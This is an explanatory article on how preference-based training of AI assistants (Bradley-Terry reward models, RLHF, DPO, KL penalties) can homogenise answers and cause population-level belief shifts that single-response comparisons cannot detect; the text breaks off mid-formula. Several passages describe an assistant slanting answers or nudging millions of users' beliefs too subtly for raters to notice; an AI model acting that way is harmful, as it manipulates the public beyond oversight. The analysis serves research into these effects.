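# Population-level effects of AI assistants that comparisons of single responses cannot register

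## What are population-level effects, and how are assistants trained on comparisons?

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a program built on a language model, a system that generates text piece by piece. Its developers train it to answer questions and carry out requests, partly by having a person compare two or more responses to the same request and pick the best. A population-level effect of an assistant is a consequence that exists only across many users, so nobody could find it by examining one conversation.

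Suppose a thousand people separately ask an assistant for the best way to reduce income inequality. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) pairs this question with an imaginary survey in which 55 percent of the public would raise the minimum wage, 20 percent would expand education and job training, 15 percent would introduce a universal basic income and 10 percent would lower taxes on the wealthy to stimulate job creation. Suppose also that the assistant gives every user a clear, courteous, well-argued case for raising the minimum wage, and that every user is satisfied. If each user had instead asked a random member of that public, about 550 would have received a recommendation to raise the minimum wage, 200 to expand education and training, 150 to introduce a basic income and 100 to lower taxes on the wealthy. Three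 of the four views are missing from the assistant's answers, even though no single answer is bad.

Length, politeness and accuracy are properties of a single response, so a reader can judge them from one answer. A population-level property belongs to the whole collection of responses, or to the people who receive them, and no single response has it. Variety across responses is such a property, and it is easy to confuse with variety within a response. If the assistant gave all thousand users the same even-handed list of all four policies, each answer would contain four views, but the answers would not differ from one another.

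An assistant can be right to give everyone the same answer. A thousand people who ask for the capital of France should all be told "Paris". *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a harder case. If half the public believes some misconception, a model should not assert it half the time. The interesting cases are open questions with several defensible answers, and questions where the best available answer may turn out to be wrong.

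### Three effects

Homogenization is a fall in the variety of what a group of people or models writes, thinks or chooses. It can affect opinions, expression or both. For example, two essays can defend opposite policies with the same structure and stock phrases. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, uses the word for a loss of diversity in model output. Readers of that output do not necessarily become more alike, since they may ignore it, rewrite it or argue with it.

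Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, define monoculture as many decision-makers, such as employers and lenders screening applicants, relying on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) widens the definition to include reliance on the same or similar datasets or models. Applied to assistants, the term covers many people who rely on one source of advice, or on several sources that make mistakes on the same questions. If a thousand people each consult a different adviser who is right nine times in ten, and the advisers err independently, about a hundred people get bad advice on any given question. If they all consult the same adviser, everyone gets good advice on about nine questions in ten and bad advice on the rest. Each person's chance of being misled is one in ten either way. The name comes from farming, where planting a single crop exposes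 all of it to the same shock, but Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, caution that a quick analogy with agriculture should not convince anyone that algorithmic monoculture is bad.

A common shift is a change in belief that goes in the same direction for many users, so it does not average out. Suppose a thousand people each estimate some quantity on a scale of 0 to 100, and a conversation with the assistant moves each estimate up or down at random, typically by ten points. These changes mostly cancel, and the group's average moves by only about a third of a point. If every conversation also raises the estimate by one point, no user could detect that increase among the larger random changes, but it raises the group's average by a full point. A common shift can happen without homogenization, because if everyone moves by the same amount, people differ from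 each other as much as before. People's estimates can also become more alike while the average stays the same.

Small effects of this kind deserve attention because assistants have so many users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on September 29, gives the company 1.2 billion weekly users, and Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman used the same number for ChatGPT. That count includes people who wanted a recipe or some computer code, not just those seeking opinions or advice. Still, if an assistant changed the view of one weekly user in a hundred on some question, always in the same direction, that would be 12 million people. *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, a report by the Polish broadcaster TVN24, puts Google's Gemini app at a billion monthly users and Meta AI at more than a billion, though monthly counts run higher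 than weekly ones and can't be compared with them directly. People have always taken advice from friends, teachers and newspapers, but those sources were many and differed among themselves, whereas a handful of assistants now answer so many people that even a slight tendency in their answers reaches millions.

### From base model to assistant

Training starts with a base model, a language model that has been pretrained on a very large body of text but not yet tuned as an assistant. Pretraining teaches it only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the result with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009.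 Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops.

All tuning after pretraining is called post-training. At every stage of training, a language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. An assistant viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt is called a policy. Each time a user asks a question, they receive one draw from that distribution. If the policy puts 99 percent of its probability on responses about the minimum wage, about 990 of the thousand users will read about the minimum wage.

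*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic sequence of post-training steps, which researchers at OpenAI applied to the base model GPT-3. The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Hired labelers wrote example answers to a sample of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to predict those answers token by token, using about 13,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model, which became InstructGPT after the later steps, already replied to requests instead of continuing them.

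Developers next collect preference data, which records which response a person chose among two or more responses to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues employed about 40 contractors as labelers and used about 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a labeler ranked between four and nine responses. The researchers then split each ranking into pairs, so four responses yielded six comparisons and nine yielded 36. Labelers also filled in a form about individual responses, rating overall quality from 1 to 7 and marking whether the response followed the instruction, made something up, gave harmful advice, expressed an opinion or expressed a moral judgment. The form had no entry for whether many other users would get the same opinion.

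To turn choices into something a computer can maximize, developers assume that every response has a hidden reward, a number for how good it is, and that people tend to choose the response with the higher reward without always doing so. (Two labelers in the InstructGPT project agreed on a comparison about 73 percent of the time, so some allowance for disagreement is necessary.) The usual version of this assumption is the Bradley-Terry model. It makes the probability that a person chooses response A over response B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

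P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With equal rewards, each response wins half the time. If A's reward is one point higher, A has a 73 percent chance of winning. That chance rises to 88 percent with a two-point lead and 95 percent with a three-point lead. Conversely, if 80 percent of raters pick A, the gap in reward is the natural logarithm of 80/20, or about 1.4. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probabilities, so only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt are meaningful.

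A reward model is fitted to preference data and gives each response a score. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from a fine-tuned language model by replacing its last layer so that it took in a prompt and one response and output one number. Fitting adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. For every pair, the training procedure computes a loss, −log σ(reward of the chosen response − reward of the rejected one), and changes the parameters to reduce it. If the model already scores the chosen response two points higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13 and the parameters change little, whereas a score two points lower gives a loss of about 2.13 and a much larger correction.

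The last step in the classic sequence is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The InstructGPT researchers drew a customer's prompt at random, had the policy generate a response, scored it with the reward model, and adjusted the policy toward responses that scored well, over 31,000 prompts. No human took part in this stage. The policy was maximizing

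average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy under training and π₀ a reference model, here the one from supervised fine-tuning. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. To compute it, one takes the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y) for each response y and averages over the responses that the policy generates. The whole second term is the KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from the reference model, and its strength is β. With β at 0.1, a response whose probability has risen from 20 to 80 percent costs 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14 points of reward. A larger β keeps the policy closer to where it began. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is reliable only for text resembling what it was fitted on, and without a restraint the policy could lose its diversity and collapse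 onto a single high-scoring answer.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is their shortcut. For any given reward function, mathematicians can write down the policy that maximizes the penalized objective: take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by e^(reward/β), and rescale so that everything sums to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved this expression for the reward. A response's reward then equals β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a term that is identical for all responses to the same prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry formula uses only a difference of two rewards, the shared term cancels, which leaves

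P(A over B) = σ(β · log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β · log(π(B)/π₀(B)))

The formula now contains only the policy and the reference model, with no separate reward. Developers can therefore fit the policy directly to the recorded choices, raising the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO uses the same pairs and has the same underlying objective, so it changes the method more than the goal.

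Leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude now go through many rounds of post-training, according to the September 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook, though their developers do not publish the full details. Developers now use preference tuning alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from an automatic check, for example of a mathematical answer, rather than from a model of human preferences. Some developers train a group of specialist models and then distill them into one. Other language models also make many of the judgments that people once made. According to Lambert, preference tuning mainly handles style and human preferences that are hard to quantify. The question about inequality also falls under preference tuning, since no program can check whether the minimum wage is the best remedy.

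### Two measures of variety

Claims that answers have become more alike need a number behind them, and two simple ones will do for most purposes.

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For responses with probabilities p, it is the sum of −p · log₂ p, in bits. If a policy has three possible responses, each with a probability of one third, the entropy is 1.58 bits, the maximum for three responses. If one response has a probability of 98 percent and the others 1 percent each, the entropy is 0.16 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of responses, which is 3 in the first case and about 1.1 in the second.

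Average pairwise similarity compares the content of responses. One scores every pair from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same) and takes the mean. Suppose three people ask how to spend a free year, and the answers are "travel around Europe by train", "tour the continent by rail" and "learn carpentry". If the score measures meaning, the two rail answers might get 0.9 with each other and 0.15 each with carpentry, for an average of 0.4. If it counts shared words, all three pairs would score near zero. Entropy would be at its maximum of 1.58 bits if each wording counted as a separate response, even though two of the answers describe the same trip.

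So the result depends on what counts as a difference. Rios-Sialer describes the diversity of a group of outputs as the average rarity of its members, where a text is rare only if texts similar to it are also rare, and holds that diversity has no meaning until someone specifies which similarities matter. If the thousand answers about inequality are compared by exact wording, their entropy would be close to ten bits, about the maximum for a thousand responses, because almost no two long responses match word for word. Their entropy is zero if they are compared by the policy they recommend, because they all recommend the same one.

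## Why can no comparison of two responses register them?

A rater who compares two answers to the question about inequality can judge which is clearer, more accurate or more useful to her, but she doesn't see the answers that a thousand other people will receive. Combining many raters' judgments doesn't produce a judgment of those thousand answers as a whole, for three reasons. The value of an answer may depend on how many other people get it. An answer may have a real effect that is too small for anyone to notice in one person. And an answer may harm someone who wasn't asked to rate it.

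### When the value depends on the mix

Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant which of two trails to hike on Saturday. Trail A is worth 10 points to a hiker who has it to herself, trail B is worth 9, and every hiker loses 1 point for each 100 people on the same trail. A rater who compares "take trail A" with "take trail B" has no crowd to think about, so she picks A, and so does every other rater. If the assistant then sends everyone to A, each hiker gets 10 − 10 = 0 points. Sending everyone to B is slightly worse, at 9 − 10 = −1. But if 525 people take A and 475 take B, the hikers on A get 4.75 points each, those on B get 4.25, and the average is about 4.5. No other split does better. (With x people on A, the total is x(10 − x/100) + (1,000 − x)(9 − (1,000 − x)/100), which peaks at x = 525.)

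An obvious repair is to look for better scores for the two answers, but no scores will work. Let r(A) and r(B) be any rewards at all, and let the policy recommend A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. Its expected reward is

p · r(A) + (1 − p) · r(B)

Always recommending A scores r(A), always recommending B scores r(B), and a half-and-half policy scores the average of the two. An average of two numbers can't exceed the larger one, so whatever the rewards are, at least one of the pure policies scores at least as well as the half-and-half policy. The same holds for every other value of p and for any number of responses, because expected reward is a sum of probabilities times rewards. The hikers get 4.5 points from an even split, 0 from "everyone to A" and −1 from "everyone to B", so no reward on single responses can rank those three policies correctly.

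Under such a reward, a mix can at most tie with the best single response. If r(A) equals r(B), every split gets the same score, so 525/475 scores no better than 1,000/0. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) points out that a policy without any randomness is always among the best under such an objective. That remains true if developers draw several responses and count only the highest-scoring one, though scoring a set of responses under several different rewards can make a mix the best policy. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes the policy that maximizes reward alone as giving all the probability to a single response, and *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) attributes the loss of variety during training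 to the same sum.

The best split depends on how many people ask about the trails, and the comparisons don't contain that information. If only 50 people ask, all of them should take A. If 200 ask, the best split is 125 on A and 75 on B, and if 1,000 ask, it is 525 and 475. The raters make the same choices in all three cases, because none of them has reason to consider how many people will ask. A training method that starts from those choices alone therefore can't find the right split in all three cases, whether or not it uses a reward model.

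The KL penalty complicates this a little, because it isn't a sum of probabilities times rewards and can make a mix the best policy. Suppose the reference model recommends each trail half the time, the rewards are 10 for A and 9 for B, and β is 10. The formula for the best policy then makes A more likely than B by a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.105, so the policy recommends A 52.5 percent of the time and B 47.5 percent. That happens to be exactly the right split for 1,000 hikers, but the same settings also give 52.5 percent when 50 people ask and all of them should take A. If the reference model had recommended A nine times in ten, the result would be 91 percent. The penalty preserves some of the reference model's mix, but it contains no information about which mix would be good for the hikers.

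### What rewards can't express in general

Reinforcement learning researchers have studied this limitation mainly for agents that take many steps. They usually work with Markov rewards, which score each step using only the current situation, the action and what immediately follows. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours and a ranking of trajectories (complete records of what happened). For each, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can capture, and they gave algorithms that construct a suitable reward or show that none exists.

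In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move with probability one third leaves her opponent nothing to exploit. Yet *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that no Markov reward makes this the only best policy. If all three moves earn the same reward, always playing rock is just as good. More generally, the paper shows that a reward determines a set of best actions in each situation, and every policy that uses only those actions is equally good under that reward, whatever proportions it uses them in.

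Just as rewards of this kind can't require variety, they can't require uniformity when several options are equally good. Skalse and Abate's other example is the instruction "always go in the same direction", which no Markov reward can express, because mixing two best policies always produces another best policy. Similarly, traffic works if everyone drives on the left or everyone drives on the right, but a reward that rates both as equally good gives the same rating to half the drivers doing each.

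A mix of answers can be valuable even without crowding, that is, when an answer's value to a user doesn't depend on how many others receive it. Suppose half the users of an assistant are pleased only by answer X, the other half only by answer Y, and the assistant can't tell them apart. Always giving X never pleases half the users. Giving each answer half the time pleases every user half the time, so a person who judges policies by how well they serve the worst-served group will prefer the mix. Skalse and Abate prove that when a developer wants to combine several rewards, such as one for each group of users, a single reward can reproduce the resulting ranking of policies only if the combination is a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, judging by the worst-served group is not a weighted sum, so no single reward can reproduce that ranking.

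A reward model that reads a whole conversation is more flexible than a Markov reward, which scores one step at a time, but it still can't specify a mix of answers. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective, including one that can give any score to each complete trajectory. It proves that even this one can't express the goal of making something happen with at least a certain probability when exceeding that probability brings no further benefit. For example, a developer might want at least 10 percent of answers about inequality to recommend lower taxes, and not care whether the share is 10 percent or 30. A reward high enough to make a 10 percent share score better than a 5 percent share will also make 100 percent score better than 10.

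Subramani and colleagues also found that objectives with a term that depends on the policy's own probabilities, such as a KL penalty, can rank policies in ways that trajectory scores can't. Some of the formalisms they compared are even more expressive and can directly express the wish about one answer in ten. But the researchers suspect that the most expressive formalisms are impractical to optimize in general, and they note that many existing reward-learning methods assume that a Markov reward can express the goal.

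One can reasonably argue that objectives of this kind are themselves defective. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences among lotteries amount to maximizing the expected value of some score exactly when they satisfy four conditions. One of these, independence, requires that if you prefer lottery L to lottery M, you still prefer L after both are mixed in the same proportion with a third lottery. Subramani and colleagues explain that a ranking of policies that no score on trajectories can reproduce must violate independence or another of the conditions, continuity, at least when the number of possible trajectories is finite. They leave open whether reasonable objectives ever do so.

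The hiking example violates independence. "Everyone to A" beats "everyone to B", with an average of 0 against −1. Replacing half of each policy with "everyone to A" leaves the first at 0 but turns the second into an even split between the trails, which averages 4.5, so the ranking reverses. It would be odd for a gambler's ranking to reverse this way, because she receives only one of the prizes, and the others don't affect its value. But all thousand hikers receive their answers on the same weekend, so the value of each answer depends on where the others are sent. The theorem applies again if one treats the whole assignment of 1,000 hikers as a single outcome and scores that, as a set-level objective does.

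### When the effect is too small to see

An answer can shift many users' beliefs in the same direction without those users affecting one another. Suppose it raises each reader's estimate of some quantity by half a point on a scale of 0 to 100, however many people read it. The effect on the public is then the sum of the effects on individual readers. A developer who knew how much harm the shift did could subtract that amount from the response's reward, and ordinary training would then account for it. The difficulty is detecting the shift.

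People's estimates differ for many other reasons. Suppose their standard deviation is 10 points, so that roughly two-thirds of people fall within 10 points of the average. An experimenter randomly assigns n people to read the answer and another n to read a neutral text, then compares the two groups' average estimates. Chance alone makes the difference between the averages vary, with a standard error of 10 × √(2/n). By the usual convention, a test should raise a false alarm only 5 percent of the time and detect a real effect 80 percent of the time, which requires an effect of about 2.8 standard errors. For a shift of half a point, solving 0.5 = 2.8 × 10 × √(2/n) gives about 6,300 people in each group. The required number grows with the inverse square of the shift, so detecting a tenth of a point would take about 157,000 people in each group.

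If InstructGPT's roughly 40 labelers were split into two groups of 20, this experiment would show an effect in about 5.3 percent of attempts, compared with 5 percent if the answer had no effect.

Preference data are even less suited to the purpose than a small experiment, because labelers record which response they prefer, not what they believed before and after reading it. A slight feeling of being pushed may influence their choice. If that feeling lowers a response's reward by 0.01, then under the Bradley-Terry model the response wins 49.75 percent of its comparisons with an otherwise equal one. Distinguishing that rate from 50 percent with the same reliability would take about 314,000 comparisons between responses that differ only in this way.

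The same shift is easy to detect across the whole user base. The average estimate of a million users has a standard error of 10/√1,000,000, or 0.01 points, so a half-point shift is fifty times the standard error. It can also matter in practice. If the estimates are centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the shift moves about 20,000 people across the midpoint, which could be where they switch from opposing a measure to supporting it.

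A precise average doesn't show what changed it, since the news may have shifted everyone's beliefs during the same month. To attribute the change to the assistant, its developer would need to give a randomly chosen group of users a different version and ask both groups the same questions. A shift isn't necessarily harmful. If most people begin with the same mistaken belief, an accurate answer should move them all in the same direction. The calculation shows only that such a shift could exist without being visible in preference data. Experiments on belief would be needed to find out whether assistants cause one.

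### When the cost falls on someone else

Suppose 200 people apply for 100 jobs, and half of them have an assistant polish their cover letters. The applicants with polished letters get 60 of the jobs and the others get 40. An applicant comparing the two kinds of letter is right to prefer the polished one, because it raises her chance of getting a job from 40 to 60 percent. But if all 200 applicants use the assistant, there are still only 100 jobs, so each applicant's chance is 50 percent, the same as if nobody had used it. The advantage of a polished letter came entirely at the expense of applicants without one. Employers may lose as well, if letters used to help them tell applicants apart.

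Statisticians say there is interference between units when one participant's outcome in an experiment depends on which treatment the others get. The standard analysis of a randomized experiment assumes there is no interference. When there is, comparing treated and untreated people can overestimate or underestimate the effect of treating everyone. In the job example, the comparison shows a gain of 20 percentage points, although treating everyone achieves nothing. In a vaccine trial, it can miss part of the benefit, because vaccinated people pass on fewer infections, which also protects the unvaccinated. One remedy is to randomize whole groups, for example by offering the assistant to every applicant in some cities and to none in others, and then comparing the cities.

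A comparison of two responses is like an experiment on one person, because it varies the response she gets while everything other people receive stays fixed. The rater can't compare a city where everyone got one response with a city where everyone got the other, so she can report only what each response does for her.

Unlike with the trails, the reward itself may be adequate here. If each polished letter gives its user 1 point and takes a total of 2 points from other people, however many letters are in circulation, the correct reward is −1. A policy that maximized that reward would stop polishing letters. The raters don't give that score because none of the loss falls on them.

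Raters can score some harms to people other than the user. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers marked responses that gave harmful advice, and a person doesn't have to be the victim to object to instructions for poisoning a neighbour. This works when a single response does visible damage. But suppose an answer benefits its user by 1 point and harms each of 10,000 strangers by a thousandth of a point. The total harm is 10 points, ten times the benefit, yet none of the strangers would notice it, let alone the rater.

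The three problems can occur together. A slightly slanted answer about an election might sway each reader too little for anyone to detect, harm citizens who never use an assistant, and matter much more once it has reached enough readers to change the result.

### Attributes that both candidates happen to share

Preference data also have more ordinary gaps. If both candidate responses are 300 words long, the choice between them doesn't show how long a response should be. If both argue for raising the minimum wage, raters can't show that they would have preferred an argument for expanding education. A developer can close such gaps by choosing better pairs, such as a 100-word response and a 300-word one, or an argument for raising the minimum wage and one for expanding education. The Community Alignment dataset similarly uses candidate responses that were deliberately made different from one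 another. With enough well-chosen pairs, the developer learns how much raters value brevity, and an ordinary reward can represent that preference.

Choosing better pairs of answers to compare wouldn't help the hikers. The raters already compared the two answers that mattered, and all agreed that A is the nicer trail. More comparisons would only confirm this.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) proposes two terms that fit this contrast. A failure is "incidental" if the available signals could reveal it but nobody has set up the measurement, and "structural" if no function of the available signals could reveal it. The gap is incidental when two candidates have equal length. Crowding on the trails is structural if comparisons of two responses are the only signals available. Bajaj, an independent researcher, classes one software bug as structural even though a programmer found it by checking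 the code against a specification, so the label depends on which signals one counts as available.

Other signals exist for population-level properties. Bajaj cites a study by Pandey of deployed AI systems in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the diversity of outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Accuracy, which is scored one output at a time, did not reveal the drop, but a measure applied to many outputs together did.

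### Could raters imagine everyone receiving the answer?

A developer could improve some choices by telling raters to "choose the response that would be better if every user received it." Suppose a third trail, C, is worth 12 points to a lone hiker but is so narrow that everyone on it loses 2 points for every 100 people there. Raters without this instruction prefer C to A, by 12 points to 10, and an assistant that follows their preference sends 1,000 people to C, where each gets 12 − 20 = −8. Raters who imagine everyone following the advice choose A, where each hiker gets 0.

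The new instructions, however, don't change the choice between A and B. Raters who imagine the crowd compare 0 with −1 and still choose A, so the assistant still sends everyone there. Even raters with perfect foresight can identify only the best single answer to give everyone, but the best policy is to give different people different answers.

An exception arises if the candidates include the response "Toss a coin, and take trail A for heads and trail B for tails." If everyone obeys, about 500 people end up on each trail and the average is 4.5 points. A rater who imagines everyone receiving this response should prefer it to both of the others, and an ordinary reward can record that preference. All users get the same text, but their coins send them to different trails. However, a hiker whose coin lands on tails gets 4 points on trail B and would get about 5 by ignoring the coin, so she has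 a reason to take trail A anyway. If enough people do this, the trails are no longer evenly used.

The instructions don't help with effects too small to see, because a rater who hasn't noticed a half-point shift can't multiply it by a million. They may help with harms to outsiders. A thoughtful rater could realize that a polished cover letter gives no applicant an advantage once every applicant has a polished letter. But she would be forecasting how a labour market responds to a new technology, which is much harder than choosing the clearer of two texts. Even on ordinary comparisons, two InstructGPT labelers disagreed about a quarter of the time.

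The developer could instead reward a visible feature of single responses that tends to accompany the desired effect, such as presenting several views. A reward model can learn to recognize such a feature, so the objection is correct up to a point. How well this works depends on whether the feature produces the effect. An answer about inequality that sets out four policies fairly may well leave its readers' opinions as varied as before. Listing both trails does little, because most hikers who read that A is worth 10 and B is worth 9 go to A. Even with the four policies, every reader gets the same list, and if people tend to favour whatever comes first, they will all lean toward the same policy.

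Training rewards a response for mentioning several views, whether or not this has the intended effect on readers' opinions. The policy learns to mention them in whatever way scores best, which can include making clear which view the reader should adopt. Checking whether mentioning several views still has the intended effect requires measuring opinions across many readers, and preference data doesn't contain those measurements.

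### Could the assistant vary its answers by user?

The other objection is that an assistant doesn't need randomness to give varied answers. A reward model scores a response together with its prompt, and prompts differ. Skalse and Abate's result allows the best actions to differ between situations, so a policy that gives one fixed answer in each situation can still give many different answers overall. If 475 of the hikers mention that they live next to trail B, and B is therefore worth 11 points to them, raters who see those prompts will choose B. The assistant then sends those 475 people to B and the other 525 to A under an ordinary reward.

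This objection is strong because much of the variety people want from an assistant is of this kind. Two people who ask whether to change careers differ in age, savings and temperament, and good advice for one may be bad for the other. An assistant that knew these things and used them well would vary its answers for reasons any rater could recognize.

But the resulting split depends on who the users are, not on how full the trails get. If only 100 of the 1,000 hikers live next to trail B, the assistant sends the other 900 to A. Moving another 375 people from A to B would raise the average from 1.9 points to about 4.7, but nothing in their prompts makes B the better choice for them.

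Suppose instead that each prompt states how many people the assistant has already sent to each trail. Raters can then see when A is too full, and they choose B in those cases. If the assistant sends each new hiker to whichever trail is better at that moment, 550 people end up on A and 450 on B, and both trails are worth 4.5 points. The best possible average is 4.51, so an ordinary reward recovers almost the entire gain when the prompt includes these counts.

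That works because each hiker gains from avoiding the crowd. A person who asks about inequality gains nothing comparable from hearing a less common view. If the prompt stated that 900 earlier users had read a case for the minimum wage, a rater who found that case the most convincing would have no reason to choose another for user 901. Any benefit from a variety of opinions goes mostly to the public, so this is again the problem of effects on people who aren't rating. The developer could tie the answer to some arbitrary detail, for example by rewarding the case for education whenever the user was born in the second half of the year. Such a rule can produce any mix of answers, but no rater would express that preference, and the developer would have to choose the proportions beforehand, using something other than comparisons of two responses.

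## What does training do to variety that the reward ignores?

A reward model scores responses one at a time, so its scores don't measure how varied an assistant's answers are. Training on those scores can still reduce variety. The best possible policy preserves the reference model's variety only among responses with exactly equal rewards. If one response scores even slightly higher than another, training with the usual settings can give it nearly all the probability.

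### How a small preference becomes a near-certainty

The training objective, average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), has exactly one best policy:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over all responses. To see why no other policy does better, one can put the rearranged form behind DPO, r(y) = β · log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z, into the objective, which then becomes

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

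The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*. Training therefore moves the policy toward a fixed target, and one can calculate how varied that target is without training anything. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) do this in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They conclude that the objectives developers set often define a target with little variety, so training would reduce variety even with unlimited computing power and perfect optimization.

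Dividing the formula for response A by the formula for response B cancels Z:

π\*(A) / π\*(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) · e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer A to B, and the reference model gives the two equal probabilities. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is ln(60/40) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. With β at 1, A is 1.5 times as likely as B, so the policy gives A 60 percent of the time, matching the raters' split. With β at 0.1, the ratio is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and the policy gives A 98.3 percent of the time. In general, the policy's odds of giving A are the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β.

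| Raters preferring A | A's share, β = 1 | A's share, β = 0.1 | A's share, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues state the same result in terms of majorities. If there are only two responses and a share p of raters prefers response y, the best policy gives y a probability proportional to π₀(y) · p^(1/β). They report that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100. For more than two responses, they use the share of people who like each response best and assume that one set of rewards can explain everyone's choices.

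That version applies to the question about income inequality. Suppose the reference model recommends the four policies equally often. With β at 1, the trained assistant matches the survey, recommending them 55, 20, 15 and 10 percent of the time. With β at 0.1, it recommends the minimum wage (55/20)^10, or about 25,000, times as often as education and training. Of a million users, about 40 would read a case for education, two for a basic income, and probably nobody for lower taxes.

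The same arithmetic applies to wording. Slocum and colleagues consider two synonyms between which people have no strong preference, and say that the best policy would choose one of them nearly all the time. If raters were split evenly, the rewards would be equal and training would preserve the reference model's mix. But a developer has to estimate the split from a sample, and with 1,000 comparisons, chance alone typically moves the result by about 1.6 percentage points. If one word wins 51.6 percent of them by chance, a β of 0.01 makes it about 600 times as likely as the other, so the assistant could use it almost every time even though raters have no real preference for it.

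Developers add the KL penalty partly to preserve variety, but it can leave very little. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that the penalty prevents collapse. It shows that if the reference model gives every response some probability, the best policy does too, because the factor e^(r/β) in the formula is never zero. This rules out collapse only in the sense of a probability falling to zero, and a response can still become too rare for most users to see. If each user has a one-in-25,000 chance of reading the case for education, there is only about a 4 percent chance that anybody among a thousand users reads it.

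Slocum and colleagues go further and attribute the lost variety to the KL penalty. Removing the penalty would make the loss worse, since a policy that maximizes reward alone can put all its probability on the top response. Their objection is that one coefficient, β, controls both the policy's variety and its closeness to the reference model. The negative of the KL divergence equals the policy's entropy plus the average log-probability that the reference model gives to the policy's responses. Raising β to get more varied answers therefore also ties the policy more closely to the reference model, including its faults.

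### When good answers tie

Equal rewards are common in training with automatic checks, where a correct answer usually earns 1 and an incorrect one 0. The exponential factor is then the same for all correct answers, so they keep the same proportions relative to each other as in the reference model. If the reference model uses one valid method fifteen times as often as another, so does the best policy. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this holds for any β. Lowering β removes wrong answers without making rare correct answers more common relative to frequent ones.

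If the rare answer has a higher reward, β determines which answer is more likely under the best policy. In one of their simulations, the common answer has a reward of 0.75 and the rare one a reward of 1, while the reference model makes the common answer about 6.7 times as likely. The best policy gives both the same probability only when β is about 0.132. At 0.15 the common answer is more likely, at 0.10 the rare one is, and at 0.01 the rare one is about ten billion times as likely. When rewards differ, this objective therefore produces a varied policy only if β, the rewards and the reference model are balanced, which developers would achieve only by luck or careful design.

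Some developers reverse the KL penalty, averaging over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's, hoping to preserve more variety. GX-Chen and colleagues also derive the best policy for this objective. Its formula is different, but answers with equal rewards again keep their original proportions, and weak penalties again tend to concentrate the probability.

The value of keeping the reference model's mix of answers depends on how good that mix is. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can be less or more varied than the text they are meant to imitate, depending on the model and the dataset. An answer may be rare because it is eccentric, or because it is a good idea that seldom appears in the pretraining text. In both cases, training keeps the answer rare if it earns the same reward as the common ones.

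GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to generate the number 1 or 2 at random. Either number in the right format earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. With the ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The formula predicts less collapse than this, because the best policy would have kept the base model's proportions.

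Sinha and colleagues offer an explanation based on how training gets to its destination. Training by gradient ascent changes the policy in small steps, and in their analysis the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes at the rate

p(A) · a(A) − p(B) · a(B)

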